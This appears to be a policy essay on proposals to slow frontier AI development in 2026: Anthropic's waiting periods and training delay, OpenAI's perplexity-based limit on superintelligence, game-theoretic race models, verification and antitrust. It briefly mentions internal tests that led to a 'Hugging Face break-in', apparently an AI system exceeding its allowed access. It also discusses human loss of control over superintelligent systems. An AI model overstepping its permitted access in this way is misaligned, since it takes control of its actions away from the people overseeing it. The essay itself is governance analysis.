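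That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and export controls. It said that opponents of regulation had vast resources and that supporters needed resources too. In June it promised substantial funding for its proposed testing law and its plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic's spending matches its essays more closely than its competitors' spending matches theirs, although a law that bound every company equally would also leave Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than being careful alone.

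Altman has changed his position more than anyone else. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's 2026 proposals partly return to his 2023 position.

The argument for a single national standard is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most. But with Congress deadlocked, overriding state laws now would remove SB 53 and leave little except the White House accord, which nobody can enforce. A company that objected only to the differences between state laws could ask Congress to keep those laws in force until it had passed a federal law at least as strong.

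## Can rival companies slow down together?

While Congress was deadlocked over AI, several companies that had been lobbying it began to ask for limits on how fast they themselves could develop AI, an approach they call pacing. Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, without halting training. Pacing works only if researchers can use the extra time to make models safer, and if a company can slow down without a less careful rival taking the lead.

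Slowing AI development became a public cause on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier companies petitioned the US government. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives 1,134, probably because people kept signing. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the letter as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary, which is a smaller request than slowing down at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to headlines that The AI Daily Brief collected, but endorsing it didn't oblige either company to delay anything.

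### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei went further on 12 September, prompted by faster AI research and the Hugging Face break-in. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, close to that of an employee.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

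A company can take only the plan's first step alone. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined Altman, Musk and Hassabis in backing the plan. Huang disagreed, and Washington dismissed it as a hoax.

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

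- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a release, a company's internal use of a model or a training run.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
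- Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Unlike the testing law Amodei proposed earlier in the year, this one clearly covers what happens inside a company, so it would probably have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

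The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to prevent the extreme case of recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks a ban on all recursive self-improvement would make little sense, because companies have used AI for years to write data filters and make their chips run more efficiently.

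### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its staff won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

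During the wait, researchers have to work with an older model. How much this slows them depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, the longest tasks a model can do are about 8% shorter when it is 14 days behind and 38% shorter when it is 75 days behind. If the doubling time fell to one month, they would be 28% and 82% shorter. A fixed waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, even if nobody notices the acceleration and tightens the rule.

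Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

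Parekh says Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior, from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of others had already moved. Parekh also says the company has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These changes matter more than the length of the delay, because six weeks without them would not make the next model safer.

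Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for caution would bring in customers. Either way, the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than if the shares had fallen.

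### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed that a company show its safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

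Most of the plans rely on alignment to make superintelligence safe. In a significant change to OpenAI's thinking, Altman and Brockman now argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

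A limit needs a measure. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token (a word or part of one) in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If p₁ to p_N are those probabilities for a text of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

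Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. The perplexity would also be 8 if half the correct tokens got a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

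OpenAI reports the negative logarithm of the typical probability a model gives to the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, so a few percentage points can evidently separate a fluent chatbot from a model that does research mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

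Limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting the computing power used in training, because it also accounts for better methods. A company that learned to train an equally good model with half the chips would stay within a computing limit but still break a perplexity limit.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and carry out long tasks, mostly through later training. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and neither would giving it a web browser or a thousand copies of itself to work with. A limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Caputo (2025),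 in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss gains from reasoning. A company at the limit would also have a strong reason to invest in whatever the limit doesn't measure.

Companies' perplexity scores are also difficult to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64, while another splits the word in two and gives each half 1/8. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first model's perplexity is 64 and the second's is 8. Regulators could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need a shared test text that no company had trained on. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity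 messen* (2026), so its rivals can't reproduce them.

Regulators couldn't tell what a model can do from even an accurate score. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The score could still be useful as an early warning, alongside tests of dangerous abilities. METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed its publication and hoped other companies would follow.

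Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't say where it lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, concludes that this amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but OpenAI hasn't given up anything by making the proposal until somebody sets a numerical threshold and a penalty for crossing it.

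### Why companies race even when they would rather not

In *Racing to the precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score wins.

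The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model represents as enmity, e. A team with e = 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it roughly that chance of a good outcome. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford to be only as safe as

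s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is any safer, the follower will undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 50% if e is 0.4, and to zero if e is 0.2. So a longer lead helps, and so does less hostility. Amodei's mix of export controls and talks with China aims at both.

More competitors increase the risk. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, e = 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Information can also increase the risk. When two such teams learn each other's skills, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because many leaders discover that they are only just ahead. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands. On this model, publishing them could increase the danger unless it leads to an agreement.

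The teams in the model can't make agreements. A simpler game shows why agreements are hard to keep. Two equal companies, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, which neither gets if there is a catastrophe. If both pace themselves, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and they share the prize equally. If one races, the risk is 20% and the racer gets three-quarters of the prize. If both race, the risk is 30% and they again share the prize equally. The table gives A's expected payoff first, then B's.

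| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 45, 45 | 20, 60 |
| A races | 60, 20 | 35, 35 |

A gains by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and end up with 35 each, although both would prefer 45.

### What verification changes

Now suppose the companies promise to pace, evaluators watch both of them, and a company that catches its rival cheating starts racing at once. A company that cheats gets 35 if it is caught immediately and 60 if it escapes. If evaluators catch cheats 60% of the time, cheating is worth 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 60 = 45, the same as keeping the promise. If they catch cheats more often than that, keeping the promise is the better choice, even though some cheats still escape and nobody is fined.

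The game also changes if the leaders think racing is more dangerous. If a single racer raises the risk to 50%, racing against a company that paces is worth only 37.5, so each company would rather pace as long as it trusts the other to do so. If both race and the risk reaches 60%, each gets 20, but a company that paces alone gets only 12.5, so a company that expects its rival to race would still rather race too. Amodei and Altman may be in a similar situation, since both say the danger is serious and both worry about being the only one to slow down.

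Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. They would need to see which models researchers use and for what in order to check a 14-day wait, and how a company uses its chips in order to check a limit on training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully arranged this yet. OpenAI's assessors have narrow access, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which is the kind of information a rival would want confirmed before slowing down.

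Checking other countries is harder, but a treaty could tolerate some uncertainty there too. The forum post *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Inspectors only had to discover cheating early enough for other governments to respond. An AI treaty could similarly keep every developer some months away from a forbidden capability, for instance by limiting how many chips each could quickly bring together. Faster AI progress would shorten that margin.

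### Where competition law stands in the way

Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court didn't accept that competition itself was dangerous. The government has also challenged a joint slowdown in technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls.

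Anthropic can decide alone to delay its own model, but a promise to wait only if OpenAI waits too would be legally riskier. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which developers all pause related research when one developer's model fails a safety test. Alaga and Schuett considered several versions, from voluntary pauses to a legal requirement, and warned that developers would have to avoid violating competition law.

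A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would remove most of the difficulty, since the companies wouldn't be making an agreement with each other. Congress could also pass an antitrust waiver. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, thinks a waiver for cooperation on safety might be useful enough to outweigh the fear that it would help the leading companies consolidate their power. A narrow waiver could let companies share incidents and test results while leaving release dates and prices to competition. But it wouldn't cover an agreement about when to train, which is the coordination that pacing most needs.

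### Days, months or years?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays from the group's model, all of them highly uncertain:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
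| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Delaying the training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only a few days because its other research continues. A run that starts in January can use everything the company has learned since November, so it produces a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate of a few days is slightly too low. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to secure the weights and improve alignment before training. Still, it shows that postponing one training run does little to slow a company down.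 The waiting period slows it more because it affects the research itself.

Lifland calls the 60- to 90-day wait a good first step but thinks it would take many years to reduce the risk to a very low level. Amodei expects great gains from one or two years. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which estimates of delays can't settle.

If Lifland is right, American companies can't gain enough time by slowing down without Chinese companies. Amodei says the Americans are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Suppose they are nine months ahead and all slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead would last 18 months, in which the Americans would make nine months' worth of normal progress, so the slowdown would gain nine months. Chinese progress might slow too, since AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that weaker American models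 would leave Chinese companies with less to distil or steal. If that cut Chinese speed by a quarter, the lead would last 36 months and the slowdown would gain 18, which is still far short of many years.

The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. In the meantime, Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds, because inspectors can count computing power, while people will argue endlessly about whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

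### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He also thinks a delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

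The argument about authoritarian states is a strong one against a pause by one country, but the AI Futures Project wants a unilateral pause only as a first step in a negotiation. Lives would be lost because of a pause, but how many depends on what it covers. If companies stopped training more powerful models but kept using their existing ones, much AI-assisted medical research could continue.

Amodei's remaining reason is harder to reconcile with his own case for pacing. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, alignment researchers could work for a long time without stronger models. Amodei can reply that some failures appear only at higher levels of capability, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. That is a reason to resume development eventually, but it doesn't show that companies need to keep advancing now.

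### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who pointed out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, objects that companies shouldn't set the pace. Their advice is hard to separate from their interests, since a rule that freezes everyone's position helps the leader, and one that holds back only the leader helps its followers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that an earlier call from Anthropic, in June, came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares.

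Amodei's November outline partly answers Karpf, because it would give an agency the power to lengthen the wait and block training. Altman and Brockman also write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. So far, though, Anthropic has chosen the 14 days and OpenAI has chosen the measure. The public has no vote on either, and Anthropic describes its steps as experiments it can end. Karpf's objection is a good reason to move these decisions to a public body. Until one exists, companies still have reason to limit their own pace, because a company that doesn't is also choosing a pace for everyone else.

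### A new plan or more time for the old ones?

Pacing, in Amodei's sense, does not lead to a safe outcome by itself. He once dismissed calls for a slowdown by asking what anyone would do with the extra time, and he now answers that it would go mostly to alignment research, better safeguards and public debate. A slowdown would give Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI the time their plans would lack in a fast takeoff. But Anthropic would still have to get its rivals to copy good practices, Google DeepMind to find a method that works, and OpenAI to release its models so that the public could learn from them.

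Open distribution is the hardest approach to combine with pacing. Zuckerberg might welcome a waiting period at Anthropic or OpenAI, since it would help open developers catch up. But a binding limit on capability would also have to cover published weights, and if regulators set it too high, they couldn't recall the weights already released.

OpenAI's proposal could become an alternative to the older plans. If governments enforced a limit on how far AI could exceed people, safety would no longer depend on aligning an AI that nobody understands. The outcome would resemble the moratorium that Convergence Analysis described, and would likewise require control over computing power and cooperation between rivals. But Altman and Brockman want the limit to rise as safety methods improve. Unless somebody is prepared to hold the limit when those methods fall short, it will only delay the companies'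 progress toward superintelligence.
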